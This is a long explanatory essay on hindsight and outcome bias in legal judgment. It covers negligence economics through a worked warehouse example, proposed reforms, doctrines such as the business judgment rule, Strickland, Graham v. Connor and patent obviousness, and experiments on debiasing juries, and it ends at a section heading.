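Philosophers have long disputed whether outcomes should also affect blame, a problem that Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named "moral luck" in 1976. Most people believe that a person deserves blame only for what she can control, yet they blame a distracted driver who hits a cyclist more than an equally distracted driver who hits nobody. Some philosophers regard the extra blame as a mistake, or as a reasonable guess about carelessness that should disappear once we know how careless each driver was. Others hold that the driver who hit the cyclist has done something worse, because what people do includes what they cause.

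In negligence cases, courts can largely avoid this dispute by deciding first whether someone was careless and then what he owes. They can't do so in criminal cases, because punishment expresses blame, and in many countries a dangerous driver faces a much longer sentence if somebody dies.

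## How does biased judgment change the precautions people take?

Biased verdicts can affect people who never go to court, because anyone who expects harsh treatment after an accident can change what they do beforehand. Economists who study accident law call care efficient when it minimizes the combined cost of precautions and accidents. In their standard model, negligence law leads people to take efficient care if courts estimate risks correctly. If courts exaggerate risks moderately, people take too much care, but if courts exaggerate them greatly, people take only the efficient amount and pay damages when something goes wrong.

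### A warehouse owner with four choices

Suppose the warehouse owner can spend nothing, $1,000, $2,500 or $5,000 a year on fire safety, and a fire would destroy $100,000 of his neighbour's stock. The efficient choice is the one that minimises

x + p(x) × L

where x is the spending on care, p(x) the risk of a fire at that level of care, and L the loss. The last three columns of the table show what the owner himself can expect to pay each year, for care and damages together. He pays damages only if he spent less than the court requires.

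| Spending on care | Risk of fire | Care plus expected loss | Owner pays: accurate court | Owner pays: court doubles the risk | Owner pays: court multiplies it by six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5% | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| $1,000 | 3% | $4,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| $2,500 | 2% | $4,500 | $2,500 | $2,500 | $4,500 |
| $5,000 | 1.5% | $6,500 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

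Spending $1,000 is efficient. Spending $2,500 would cost another $1,500 but prevent only another $1,000 of expected loss, so under the Hand formula an accurate court would not require it. The owner spends $1,000 and owes nothing if a fire happens anyway.

A court that doubles every risk thinks that raising spending on care from $1,000 to $2,500 would prevent $2,000 of expected loss, so it requires the owner to spend $2,500. If he kept spending $1,000, he would also face a 3% chance of owing $100,000, for a total expected cost of $4,000. He therefore spends $2,500, and the combined expected cost of care and fires rises by $500 a year.

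A court that multiplies every risk by six requires the owner to spend $5,000 on precautions. In this case, the owner does better to ignore the standard, spend $1,000, and pay for the damage from any fire.

With these figures, exaggeration by a factor of less than 1.5 changes nothing, a factor between 1.5 and 5 produces too much care, and a factor above 5 restores the efficient level. In Fischhoff's first experiment and the railroad case, knowing the outcome multiplied the estimated odds by about 2 to 2.8 on average. At risks this low, odds and probabilities are almost the same, so these multipliers fall in the range where the owner overspends. The ranges would differ for other precautions.

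Bigus and Georgiou derive a general version of this result for auditors. People are better off meeting an inflated standard as long as the extra care costs less than the damages they would expect to owe if they took only the efficient level of care. The warehouse owner would expect to owe $3,000, so the owner would meet the standard if the court overestimates the risk by a factor of two, when the extra care costs $1,500, but not by a factor of six, when it costs $4,000.

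Even if the owner doesn't know which kind of court he will face, $2,500 is still his cheapest choice when more than half of courts double the risk and the rest estimate it correctly. But the model also assumes that an owner who falls short of the standard pays for every fire, including those that more care would not have prevented, although a claimant is supposed to prove causation. Raising spending from $1,000 to $2,500 would prevent only one fire in three. If courts could tell which one, an owner who spent $1,000 would expect to pay another $1,000 in damages, for a total of $2,000. That is less than $2,500, so he would still spend the efficient amount even if the court doubled the risk. Courts can seldom tell accidents apart so precisely, and jurors who think a fire was bound to happen without the extra care may not try.

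### The drift towards strict liability

Jeffrey Rachlinski, who ran the drawbridge experiment with Kim Kamin, discussed extreme bias in a 1998 article, *A Positive Psychological Theory of Judging in Hindsight*. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* (Peters, 1999) summarises his argument: defendants facing extreme bias keep their costs down by taking the efficient level of care and accepting liability, much as they would under strict liability. Under strict liability, the warehouse owner would pay for every fire however careful he had been, so he would spend $1,000 a year on precautions, the amount that minimises his total cost. That total would average $4,000 a year instead of $1,000, and he might close the warehouse. Closing it need not be a waste, since the other $3,000 is a real loss that the neighbour would otherwise bear.

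Strongly biased negligence law is still worse than open strict liability, because the court declares that someone who took exactly the right amount of care was careless. A professional can lose her reputation over that finding, and in the United States it can contribute to an award of punitive damages. Either would change the owner's calculation. If each finding cost him $200,000 instead of $100,000, spending $1,000 on care would cost him $7,000 a year in total, and he would spend $5,000 on care instead. Bigus and Georgiou likewise find that auditors take excessive care when judges both underrate their effort and award punitive damages.

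Some of the drift may not come from bias. In *Must Torts Be Wrongs?*, Sanders, Kugler and colleagues report four studies of accidents between strangers. Depending on the situation, a substantial percentage of people held someone liable who had not been negligent, though many applied the negligence standard when told to decide as jurors. People who think whoever causes a loss should pay for it would find against the warehouse owner even if they estimated the risk perfectly, so correcting for hindsight would not change their verdict.

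### Peters's case for waiting

Philip Peters, a law professor at the University of Missouri, accepts that hindsight bias and outcome bias are real and hard to remove. But he warns lawmakers against responding with reforms that favour defendants, because other features of the legal system already favour them.

Most injured people never sue. Peters cites a California study in which about one negligently injured patient in ten filed a claim, and a New York study that found one claim for every 7.6 negligent injuries. People hurt by careless drivers claim most often, but fewer than half of them do. Careless people therefore pay for only a fraction of the harm they cause, and Peters suggests that fear of biased verdicts may make up some of the difference. He draws on the economic theory of the second best, which holds that when a system has two faults that pull in opposite directions, correcting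 only one of them can make the result worse.

That is a good reason for caution, but the faults do not always offset each other. Suppose only 40% of neighbours would sue the warehouse owner. With an accurate court he would still spend $1,000, because doing nothing would cost him $2,000 a year in expected damages. If the court instead judges the risk to be twice what it was, meeting its standard costs $2,500, spending $1,000 costs $2,200 including expected damages, and doing nothing still costs $2,000. He now takes no care, because the court's bias has raised the standard without raising the damages he expects to pay if he does nothing. Peters's argument works better where victims do sue but careless defendants escape liability at trial, because a harsher jury then increases the damages that careless people can expect to pay.

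His evidence suggests that juries clear many careless defendants. Four in five jurors in a Delaware study agreed that people are too quick to sue, and only a third thought most people who sue have legitimate grievances. In a study of malpractice verdicts, doctors won 58% of the cases the insurer's own consultants had called indefensible. Anaesthesiologists who reviewed twelve scenarios based on real trials disagreed significantly with the jury in five. In four of those, the jury had cleared a physician whose care the anaesthesiologists considered inappropriate.

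Peters does not address a weakness in these comparisons. The insurer's consultants knew that a patient had been hurt, and the anaesthesiologists may have known too. Doctors rate the same care more harshly when they know of a bad outcome, so some of the "indefensible" cases may have been defensible. The studies show that juries are more lenient than medical reviewers, but both groups could still be too harsh.

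Jurors may also blame a victim more when the injury is severe, because doing so reassures them that the same thing will not happen to them. Psychologists call this defensive attribution. In an experiment by Neal Feigenson and colleagues on cases where both sides were at fault, participants assigned more of the fault to the claimant when the injury was more severe. Peters also doubts that people deciding alone, from a short summary, behave like jurors who hear full evidence and must defend their views to one another. He would try even-handed changes to trial procedure before changing the standard of care.

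### Lowering the standard or raising the burden of proof

Others have proposed compensating for the bias directly. Hal Arkes and Cindy Schipani considered judging doctors only by whether they had acted in good faith, but rejected the idea. In 1998 Christine Jolls, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler suggested requiring claimants to prove negligence by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". They acknowledged that this might overcorrect and called for more research.

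A lower standard of care works only if lawmakers know how biased the courts are. Suppose a new law makes the warehouse owner negligent only if the next level of precaution would have prevented expected losses of at least three times its cost.

| Court's estimate of the risk | Owner's spending under the ordinary rule | Owner's spending under the lower standard |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | $1,000 | Nothing |
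| Doubled | $2,500 | $1,000 |
| Multiplied by six | $1,000, and he pays for any fire | $2,500 |

The new law corrects for the bias of a court that overestimates the risk by a factor of two. But an accurate court would now require no care, which would waste $1,000 a year, twice the waste the law was meant to prevent. With the most biased court, the lower standard is just low enough for the owner to meet, so he starts to overspend on precautions. Better training for judges could backfire in the same way if it reduced their exaggeration of the risk from sixfold to twofold, even though it would make their verdicts more accurate.

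Bigus and Georgiou reach the same conclusions about auditors, and find that limiting damages does not produce efficient care either. If a court judges the risk to be twice what it was, a warehouse owner spends $2,500 on precautions when damages are capped above $50,000 and nothing when the cap is lower. For countries without punitive damages, Bigus and Georgiou suggest raising the standard of care so high that nobody tries to meet it. This works in the model, but it amounts to holding people strictly liable while also accusing them of carelessness. Russell Korobkin and Thomas Ulen proposed wider use of strict liability itself, under which courts don't have to decide what was reasonable or accuse anyone of carelessness.

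Raising the burden of proof is similarly hard to calibrate. "Clear and convincing" has no official number, but suppose it means 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. If hindsight bias doubled a jury's odds of negligence, the jury would find against a defendant only when an unbiased jury would have put the probability at 60% or more. If the bias multiplied the odds by six, that threshold would be 33%. The higher burden would also apply to facts that hindsight hardly distorts, such as whether a driver ran a red light.

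Rachlinski (2000), in *Heuristics and Biases in the Courts*, rejects the proposal because it "treats the symptom, not the disease" and could correct too little or too much. He adds that correcting for hindsight alone could unfairly favor defendants, since the bias tends to help claimants and is only one of many that affect a court. Civil engineers, he notes, multiply their estimate of the support a building needs by a safety factor of three to eight. They can err toward too much support because extra steel costs little compared with a collapse. A court has no safe direction in which to err, since every allowance for the defendant disadvantages someone who may have been injured by carelessness.

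### How much of the harshness needs correcting?

All these adjustments treat the whole effect of knowing an outcome as error. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, objects that some of this effect may be rational inference of the kind Hedden defends, because a defendant often knew more about the risk than he can or will now reveal. Sanchirico found only two references to this possibility in the legal literature on hindsight bias, both in footnotes.

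He does not deny that the bias exists, but lowering the standard by the full measured effect would excuse some people who had private warning of the danger. This problem may be smaller for an auditor, whose files can record nearly everything she did, so that the outcome adds little evidence, than for a factory manager, who may be the only person who knows what the night shift told him.

### Do people really take too much care?

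The clearest field evidence that liability changes precautions comes from medicine, where critics say doctors order tests and treatments mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan, in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), studied elderly Americans with serious heart disease. In states that passed laws directly limiting malpractice liability, hospital spending on these patients fell by 5% to 9% with no substantial effect on deaths or complications, so some of the earlier care had apparently done little except protect doctors.

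That result does not show that hindsight bias was responsible. Doctors might practise defensively because lawsuits are slow and humiliating even when the doctor wins, or because they overestimate their chance of being sued. Patients or insurers also usually pay for the tests, so a doctor who can meet an inflated standard by ordering more of them has no reason to pay damages instead. Even an extreme bias might therefore produce more testing rather than the drift towards strict liability that Rachlinski described.

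The history of trusts connects defensive behaviour more closely to judgment by results. Rachlinski recounts that English courts in the eighteenth century kept a short list of approved investments, at first only government bonds. A trustee who bought anything else had to repay the loss if it fell in value, while one who kept to the list was not liable. Trustees therefore held mostly low-risk, low-yield securities, and their beneficiaries earned lower returns. Rachlinski regards the law of trustees' liability as a case of hindsight bias in the courts. But the list itself also encouraged caution, and nobody can say how trustees would have invested if courts had judged their other choices fairly.

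To isolate the effect of bias, researchers would need to compare people who face the same chance of a lawsuit and the same damages but whose judges differ in how much outcomes sway them.

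## Which legal rules keep outcomes from deciding liability?

Some legal rules change the question a court decides, so that it examines something that depends less on the outcome, such as how a board of directors reached its decision or what other surgeons normally do. Others, such as a lower standard of care or a higher burden of proof, keep the question the same and are meant to offset the court's errors. Gulati, Rachlinski and Langevoort (2004) argue in *Fraud by Hindsight* that a remedy has to limit either what courts decide or what evidence they see, because people who know about hindsight bias still show it. By that test, several well-known rules against hindsight are weak, since they do little more than require judges to ignore the outcome.

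### Company directors

When shareholders sue over a decision that lost money, American courts apply the business judgment rule. They presume that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and believed that the decision would benefit the company, as Delaware's supreme court explained in *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984). Directors who stood to gain personally lose this protection. For other directors, the court does not consider whether the decision was sensible unless the shareholders rebut the presumption.

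Insolvency specialists in experiments by Strohmaier and colleagues rated a rescue plan much lower when they knew that the company had gone bankrupt. A court applying the business judgment rule would ask what the chief executive had read, whom he had consulted and whether he stood to profit, rather than rate the plan itself.

Directors can also lose under this rule when a decision seems to have turned out well. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Trans Union's directors agreed to sell the company for $55 a share when the shares were trading at about $38. They approved the sale at a two-hour meeting after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, without reading the agreement or commissioning a valuation. Delaware's supreme court held that they were grossly negligent in failing to inform themselves, and that the high price did not excuse them.

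In May 2025, Texas wrote the presumption into statute for companies listed on a stock exchange and for others that opt in. Shareholders of those companies must also prove something worse than carelessness, such as fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law. Trans Union's directors would probably have won under that statute.

### Professional custom and safety standards

In medical cases, courts have traditionally accepted the profession's custom as the standard of care. Under the leading English decision, *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepted what he did. The court then has to find out what doctors did at the time, and a patient's death is little evidence of that. In an ordinary negligence case, common practice is only evidence of what was reasonable, because a whole trade may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.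 Learned Hand gave that reason in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about two tugboats that sailed into a storm without working radios.

Deferring to custom can also protect a bad custom, because a court that always defers never finds out whether the custom is wrong. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a 32-year-old woman had lost much of her sight to glaucoma. Her eye doctors had not tested for it because the profession did not routinely test patients under 40, of whom only about one in 25,000 had the disease. Washington State's supreme court still held them negligent, since the test was simple and cheap. At a hypothetical $5 per test, testing would be worthwhile under the Hand formula if it prevented more than $125,000 of harm for each patient with the disease, leaving aside the cost of false alarms. Hindsight may have drawn the judges' attention to the one patient in 25,000, but the custom may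 also have been wrong.

In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many American courts, approved a new standard for medical malpractice based on the care that similar doctors regard as competent. The standard gives courts more room to reject a customary practice. That may improve medicine, but it also means courts may again judge whether a customary practice was good enough, and hindsight can distort that judgment.

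A standard that a regulator fixed in advance is easier to apply than a custom. If an electrical code requires an inspection every five years and the warehouse owner had one three years ago, the court only has to check a date. The regulator also chose the interval without knowing which warehouse would burn. American courts usually treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence of care, not as a complete defence, but there are exceptions. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a patient whose catheter had burst during a heart procedure could not sue under state law over the device's safety, because federal regulators had approved it after a full review.

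Peters describes proposals to make such protection much more common. Rachlinski, for example, suggested replacing the jury's idea of reasonable care with reliable customs, and Korobkin and Ulen suggested relying more on safety regulators. Peters expects insurers and manufacturers to welcome these ideas, which is one reason he urges caution. A regulation may be out of date, or the industry may have helped write it.

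### Defence lawyers and police officers

A defendant can ask a court to overturn his conviction or sentence because his lawyer was incompetent. In *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), the Supreme Court warned that it is easy to find fault with a defence that failed. It told courts to strongly presume that the lawyer's conduct fell within the wide range of reasonable professional help. The defendant must rebut that presumption and show a reasonable probability that competent help would have changed the outcome.

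Under *Strickland*'s presumption, the judge still evaluates the lawyer's choices knowing that they ended in a conviction, but the threshold is so high that a moderate bias may not affect the ruling. The high threshold also defeats some good claims, partly because a judge may accept a strategic reason for an omission even if the lawyer never thought of that reason. The presumption protects convictions more than lawyers, because courts apply ordinary rules of professional negligence without it when a client sues the lawyer for damages.

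The Supreme Court took a similar approach to police force in *Graham v. Connor* (1989). Officers had handcuffed and injured a diabetic man who had gone into a shop for orange juice to treat an insulin reaction, then hurried out. The Court held that judges and juries must assess the force from the standpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, who may have only seconds to decide, rather than with "the 20/20 vision of hindsight". They consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat, and whether he was resisting or fleeing.

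These factors direct attention to the encounter, but jurors must still judge whether a threat seemed immediate, and knowing how the encounter ended may change their judgment. Courts have therefore often withheld later discoveries from juries. *Hindsight Evidence* reports that most courts have followed *Sherrod v. Berry* and excluded evidence that a dead suspect was unarmed, even though it can help show what the officer saw.

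Some appeals courts had also ignored what happened before the moment of danger. In *Barnes v. Felix*, a Texas officer stopped a driver over unpaid tolls, jumped onto the doorsill as the car began to move, and shot him. The appeals court considered only the two seconds or so before the shots, when the officer was clinging to the moving car. In May 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach and told courts to consider the events leading up to the shooting as well. This involves no hindsight, because the officer already knew about those events when he fired.

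### Patents

Judges have worried about hindsight in patent cases for over a century, and researchers have tested some of the resulting rules directly. An inventor can't patent something that would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. US courts now judge obviousness as of the date of the patent application, but Karshtedt (2021) points out in *Nonobviousness* that they may do so long afterwards. By then they have the invention and a document explaining how it works. Hindsight bias here usually hurts the person who sues, because an accused infringer can win by showing that the patent is invalid.

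"Obvious" is an even vaguer standard than "reasonable care". Mandel notes in *A Nonobvious Comparison* (2016) that neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has defined it, and that it has no equivalent of the Hand formula. He also reviews his own experiments, which used simplified versions of two real patent disputes. One involved a baseball marked with finger positions so that children could learn to pitch without a coach, and the other involved a plastic fishing lure with salt mixed into it. All the mock jurors read about a problem and the earlier products and publications in the field, and half then read one more sentence that revealed the invention. Lunney and Johnson ran a similar experiment in *Not So Obvious after All* (2012), using a cheap toothbrush designed to clean between and behind the teeth.

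| Invention | Called obvious without seeing the solution | Called obvious after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball (Mandel) | 34% | 71% |
| Fishing lure (Mandel) | 23% | 54% |
| Toothbrush (Lunney and Johnson) | 48% | 70% |

Mandel calls the effect larger than in other legal judgments, but his gaps of 37 and 31 percentage points are about the same as the 34-point gap in the drawbridge experiment. The claim better fits his first results, gaps of 52 and 36 points, which Lunney and Johnson quote from his original article, *Patently Non-Obvious* (2006). The later baseball figures combine that study with an identical second one.

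Lunney and Johnson doubt that these gaps show bias. They note that Mandel asked one group whether *a* solution would be obvious and the other whether *this* solution was. The difference in wording may matter, but someone who can't think of any solution has a good reason to call the problem hard. Lunney and Johnson also object that a page of background is much less than a jury would hear, so participants may sensibly have treated the solution as information about how hard the problem was. This is Hedden's argument in another form, and it could explain part of the gap. They argue less convincingly that knowledge of the invention isn't hindsight because it arose at the time of invention and not afterwards, since the legal test is what a skilled person would have found without that knowledge.

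In another version of the toothbrush experiment, participants saw four possible designs and were told that only one had ever been developed, but not which one. The real design was called obvious by 38%, not significantly different from the 48% who called a solution obvious without seeing any design. This suggests that an invention seems less inevitable when people see it beside plausible alternatives, much as Kneer and Skoczeń found when they showed people two possible endings to the flood story. It doesn't show that courts are free of the bias, because a court always knows which design succeeded. The order of the designs may also have affected the answers, since 90% called the first one obvious and only 6% the last.

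### How patent courts try to avoid hindsight

The Federal Circuit, which hears most American patent appeals, used to require specific evidence to find an invention obvious, rather than a general impression. The evidence had to show that something had taught, suggested or motivated the invention's combination of older ideas. According to a commentary in the *Harvard Law Review*, *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), this test was largely meant to combat hindsight bias and make decisions more predictable, but it raised concerns that too many patents were being issued. The required evidence may not exist for a combination that everyone in the field considers trivial, because people may not bother to write it down.

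In *KSR*, a patent case, the Supreme Court rejected rigid use of the Federal Circuit's test and warned courts about the distortion that hindsight causes. While the case was pending, *Patently Non-Obvious II* (Mandel, 2007) reported new experiments in which neither that test, the Supreme Court's older framework, nor a warning to the jury significantly reduced the bias. The Supreme Court has not revisited the question since. In October 2025 it declined to hear *Purdue Pharma v. Accord Healthcare*, another patent case, which Khzam and Wood (2025) use to introduce *Understanding And Managing Jurors' Hindsight Bias*.

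The older framework comes from *Graham v. John Deere* (1966). Judges first establish what already existed, how the invention differed from it and how skilled people in the field were. They can then consider objective signs, such as whether the industry had long needed a solution and whether others had tried and failed. Lunney and Johnson use the case to show that the framework itself does little to protect against hindsight. Graham had rearranged the parts of a plough so that its shank could flex along its whole length. The Supreme Court reasoned that anyone who knew that more flexing would help would immediately have seen what to do. But nobody had known at the time why his arrangement worked, so the Court used an insight drawn from the invention to declare it obvious, even though it warned against this in the same opinion.

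Long-felt need is more useful because it concerns events before the invention. In 1897 a federal appeals court considered a sewing machine improvement that by then looked very simple. The court upheld the patent, partly because the manufacturers' mechanics had failed to think of the improvement for 20 years. One of those manufacturers later used it in more than nine million machines.

The strength of this evidence depends on its likelihood ratio. Suppose ten firms are looking for a solution, and each has a 20% chance of finding it within a year if it is obvious and a 1% chance if it is difficult. If they work independently, the chance that all ten fail is about 11% for an obvious solution and 90% for a difficult one, so their failure is about eight times as likely if the solution is difficult. But their failure would be weak evidence if few firms had really tried, or if the invention depended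 on a material that had only just become available.

Courts also consider what happened after the invention, such as strong sales, copying by competitors and licensing. Lunney and Johnson find it odd that judges condemn hindsight and then insist on using these facts. The two can be consistent, since large profits suggest that competitors would have made the product earlier if they had thought of it. But sales may also reflect good advertising, so they are less reliable evidence than a record of failed attempts. In Mandel's 2006 experiment, this kind of evidence did not eliminate the bias.

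Protection against hindsight can also go too far. Before the Federal Circuit began work in 1982, obviousness accounted for about 65% of patent holders' losses in infringement appeals. That share fell below 5% by 2005 and recovered to nearly 20% after *KSR*. Lunney and Johnson attribute the decline partly to an exaggerated fear of hindsight and partly to the Federal Circuit's view of patents as ordinary property. Their figures don't establish how much of the decline was a mistake.

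### "Fraud by hindsight"

Investors who lose money often accuse a company of having hidden bad news. To prove securities fraud, they must show that the company's managers knew a statement was misleading or were reckless about it. In *Denny v. Barber* (1978), investors complained that a bank had issued optimistic reports before its loans went bad. Judge Henry Friendly rejected the complaint as alleging "fraud by hindsight", and pointed to unforeseen shocks such as the rise in oil prices. Courts seldom repeated the phrase until 1990, when Judge Frank Easterbrook used it more broadly in *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young*. He wanted evidence from the time of the statement, not just a contrast between good news and later bad news. Opinions using the phrase then rose from an average of about two a year to nearly 27.

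Gulati and colleagues studied whether courts that used the phrase "fraud by hindsight" were correcting a bias or looking for a reason to dismiss cases early. They collected 1,097 opinions in securities class actions from 1991 to 2002, and 29% used the phrase. Defendants won 70% of the rulings that used it and 47% of the others. The researchers compared what courts did with what they would expect if courts were really trying to reduce hindsight bias.

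| | If courts were correcting the bias | What courts did |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of the case | Use the doctrine after seeing the evidence | Used it before the evidence was gathered in 93% of opinions |
| Issue | Apply it to whether an early warning sign was important | Applied it to the managers' state of mind in over 98% of cases |
| Method | Compare managers with standards fixed in advance | Warned about hindsight, then trusted their own impressions |
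| Bias that helps defendants | Correct that too | Left it alone |
| Development | Refine the doctrine with experience | Extended it without refining it |

The stage of the lawsuit matters because an outcome is weaker evidence once the judge has seen what the managers saw. Before the investors can demand internal documents, a failed forecast is some evidence of deceit, sometimes strong evidence. For example, if a company announces that its chief executive is leaving after a dispute with the board, it almost certainly knew about the dispute five minutes earlier, and probably a week earlier.

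Hindsight bias can help defendants when a company has attached a warning to an optimistic forecast. After things go wrong, the warning looks more prominent than it did to investors at the time, so judges may decide that nobody could have been misled. Courts that worried about hindsight in general would guard against this effect too.

Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look. Securities cases that survive an early motion to dismiss almost always settle, so a judge who fears a biased verdict may have no later chance to prevent one. But that applies to all such cases, so it doesn't explain why, from 1997 to 2002, only 3% of the opinions with the phrase came after the evidence was in, compared with 12% of the others. The figure of 98% is weaker evidence, because Gulati and colleagues concede that the two issues nearly merge early in a case, when judges infer what managers knew from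 how important the information would have seemed. The gap in defendants' success rates doesn't show that the doctrine caused dismissals either, since a judge may add the phrase after deciding that a complaint is weak.

The best evidence comes from the 125 opinions that Gulati and colleagues read closely. Courts rejected the outcome as unreliable evidence of fraud in only four of them. In most of the others, the judge considered the outcome fully and found it insufficient. The researchers' conclusion that the doctrine mainly helps judges manage their caseload is persuasive, especially because all three researchers had previously linked the doctrine to hindsight bias.

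Bainbridge and Gulati (2002) argued in *How Do Judges Maximize?* that judges rely on rules of thumb in securities cases to avoid analysing their full complexity. Langevoort (2002) summarises the theory in *Are Judges Motivated to Create "Good" Securities Fraud Doctrine?*: few judges find these cases satisfying or expect to gain a reputation from them, so they put in as little effort as they can.

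The Supreme Court also rejected a rule that would have reduced hindsight bias. In 1987, Easterbrook proposed that companies need not disclose merger talks until the parties had agreed on a price and structure. A court could check whether they had agreed, regardless of what happened later. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court chose instead to weigh the probability of the merger against its importance to the company. Judges therefore have to estimate, after a merger has happened, how likely it once was.

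### Careless decisions with good paperwork

When courts examine procedure, people can prepare for a lawsuit by improving their records instead of their decisions. After *Van Gorkom*, boards routinely paid investment banks for letters stating that the price of a deal was fair. A board that has already made up its mind can commission such a letter, schedule a second meeting and have probing questions recorded in the minutes. A warehouse owner could likewise hire a lenient consultant and keep the report on file.

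Minutes of a long meeting are evidence of care only if careless boards produce them less often than careful ones. As lawyers learn what courts look for, everyone produces the same minutes, and courts can no longer use them to tell careful boards from careless ones. Keeping such records is also easier for a large company than for a small landlord or a nurse on a busy night shift, who may have decided carefully without writing down the reasons.

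Records are still valuable because they preserve what someone knew before the outcome. An auditor's notes on why she accepted a figure give a court evidence of her reasoning to weigh against the company's later collapse, and writing them may have made her think harder. The danger is greatest when a court treats the existence of a procedure as proof that the procedure was good.

If the court does judge the quality of the procedure, the outcome can again influence the court's judgment. Supervisors in the study by van Sassen and colleagues criticised the same reasoning more when the patient had done badly. A judge reviewing a company's bankruptcy could decide that the one report the directors didn't read was the one that mattered. Procedural rules therefore protect best against hindsight when they depend on facts a court can check, such as the date of an inspection or whether a director owned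 shares in the buyer. However, those requirements are also the easiest to satisfy without taking care.

### Why some defendants get protection and others don't

The business judgment rule limits the use of hindsight against directors, and *Graham v. Connor* does the same for police officers. Drivers, landlords and most manufacturers have no comparable protection, although jurors judge them after an accident too. Few jurors have run a company or designed a chemical plant, yet the plant's owner has to defend its safety under the ordinary standard of reasonable care. This makes it hard to justify the difference by arguing that hindsight affects people more when a task is unfamiliar.

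The difference makes more sense if courts had other reasons for these rules. In *Joy v. North* (1982), a federal appeals court justified the business judgment rule partly by the difficulty of judging business decisions afterwards. The court also reasoned that shareholders choose to take risks and that fear of liability would make directors too cautious. In *Strickland*, the Supreme Court worried that close scrutiny would discourage lawyers from accepting appointed cases. Courts deferred to medical custom largely because judges and jurors know little about medicine, and they did so long before psychologists measured hindsight bias.

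Patent law provides the best evidence that concern about hindsight can shape a rule. The judges in the sewing-machine case recognised that the invention seemed simple only in retrospect and looked for historical facts to correct that impression. Their correction also helped the plaintiff, whereas most of the other rules favour defendants.

A rule may reduce hindsight bias even if courts adopted it for another reason, but that reason is a poor guide to who else the rule should protect. If the aim is to reduce hindsight bias, the best candidates are people whose conduct a court can compare with a sound standard that existed before they acted. A manufacturer that met an up-to-date safety standard would then have a stronger claim to protection than a board whose main evidence of care is its own minutes.

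## Which courtroom procedures reduce the bias?

When no special rule protects a defendant, the influence of hindsight depends largely on how the court runs the trial. A judge can warn jurors about hindsight, or a lawyer can describe other ways events might have gone. The court can also keep some facts about the outcome from the people judging the conduct. Asking people to write down reasons for other outcomes has often reduced the bias in experiments, but courts can hardly make a jury do it. Any judge could give a simple warning, but warnings have mostly failed to reduce the bias.

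### Why a warning is not enough

Early experimenters warned people about hindsight bias, urged them to try harder, or paid them a little for accurate estimates. None of this made much difference, according to Peters, probably because people absorb an outcome without noticing that it has shifted their judgment. The psychologist Hal Arkes thought that people urged to try harder would only put more effort into the same flawed approach.

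A juror who believes the warning still doesn't know how far to adjust. Weber, Albrecht and colleagues, in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, cite three conditions for correcting a bias: people must want to correct it, know its direction and size, and be able to compensate for it. Telling jurors that hindsight is 20/20 gives them a reason to correct the bias and tells them its direction, but not its size. The threshold in the warehouse case was 2%. A juror who estimates the risk at 4%, and knows that this is probably too high, can't tell whether to lower the estimate to 3% or to 1%.

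### Instructions that did better

*Debiasing the Outcome Effect* (Clarkson, Emby and Watt, 2002) tested several instructions on mock jurors deciding whether an auditor was negligent in failing to detect a fraud. A plain warning described hindsight bias and mentioned that researchers had found it in jurors' judgments of auditors, but it was only weakly effective. A longer version added that jurors know things the auditor could not have known, such as that a recession would deepen, and that using this knowledge is "certainly inappropriate and unfair". Another instruction stressed that a negligent auditor could face a severe fine or expulsion from the Institute of Chartered Accountants. The last two instructions both reduced the outcome effect significantly. *Hindsight Evidence* reports that the instruction about consequences brought judgments back to roughly the level of people who knew of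 no bad outcome.

Both instructions would need changes before a court could use them. An outcome can be fair evidence of carelessness, so a judge who calls every use of it unfair may be telling jurors to ignore evidence. The threat of expulsion gives jurors a reason for leniency unrelated to what the auditor knew. It may have made participants reluctant to find anyone negligent, which could have offset the bias without removing it.

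The timing of an instruction may matter as well as its wording. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, suspected that earlier instructions failed because people read them after the facts, when the bias had already formed. He recruited 132 US residents online and gave each one of two short cases. In one, a student films a prank, jumping out at his roommate in a mask with a fake gun, and the roommate's elderly grandfather has a heart attack. In the other, a speaker tells a rally to "use any means necessary" to get a law passed, and the next day supporters kill two congressmen. Before reading the case, half the participants read a prompt explaining that people overestimate the likelihood of things they know happened, and asking them to view the facts as someone who did not know the outcome.

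Participants who read the prompt put the likelihood of injury at 41.9% on average, compared with 56.0% among those who did not. The difference was significant for the two cases together (p = 0.007) and for the prank alone (p = 0.018). For the rally alone, it was significant only at the looser 90% confidence level that Conklin adopted (p = 0.073).

Conklin had no foresight group, so we don't know what people would have estimated without learning of the injuries. The prompt told participants that such estimates tend to be too high, and they may have lowered their answers for that reason alone. If the prompt would have lowered estimates just as much among people who didn't know of the injuries, it didn't correct hindsight bias. Conklin also didn't test the same prompt placed after the facts, so the experiment can't show that timing made the difference. The idea is still worth testing properly,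 because a judge could read out such a prompt in half a minute and use the same wording in nearly every case. Peters had recommended giving instructions earlier in the trial in 1999.

Weber and colleagues found that explaining why an outcome should be disregarded may also help. They asked 52 psychology students and 49 forensic professionals to rate the risk that a young man who had killed his mother would offend again after prison. Students who learned that he later committed a violent offence rated the risk higher. An instruction to disregard the offence, because nobody could have known of it at the time of the assessment, reduced the bias. The professionals showed no significant bias even without the instruction, but with only 13 to 22 of them in each group, the study could have missed a moderate bias. Fischhoff's students hardly improved when he asked them to answer as if they had not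 known the outcome, so the explanation may be why Weber's instruction worked. Weber's students may also have inferred from it what answer the researchers wanted.

### Writing down how things could have gone differently

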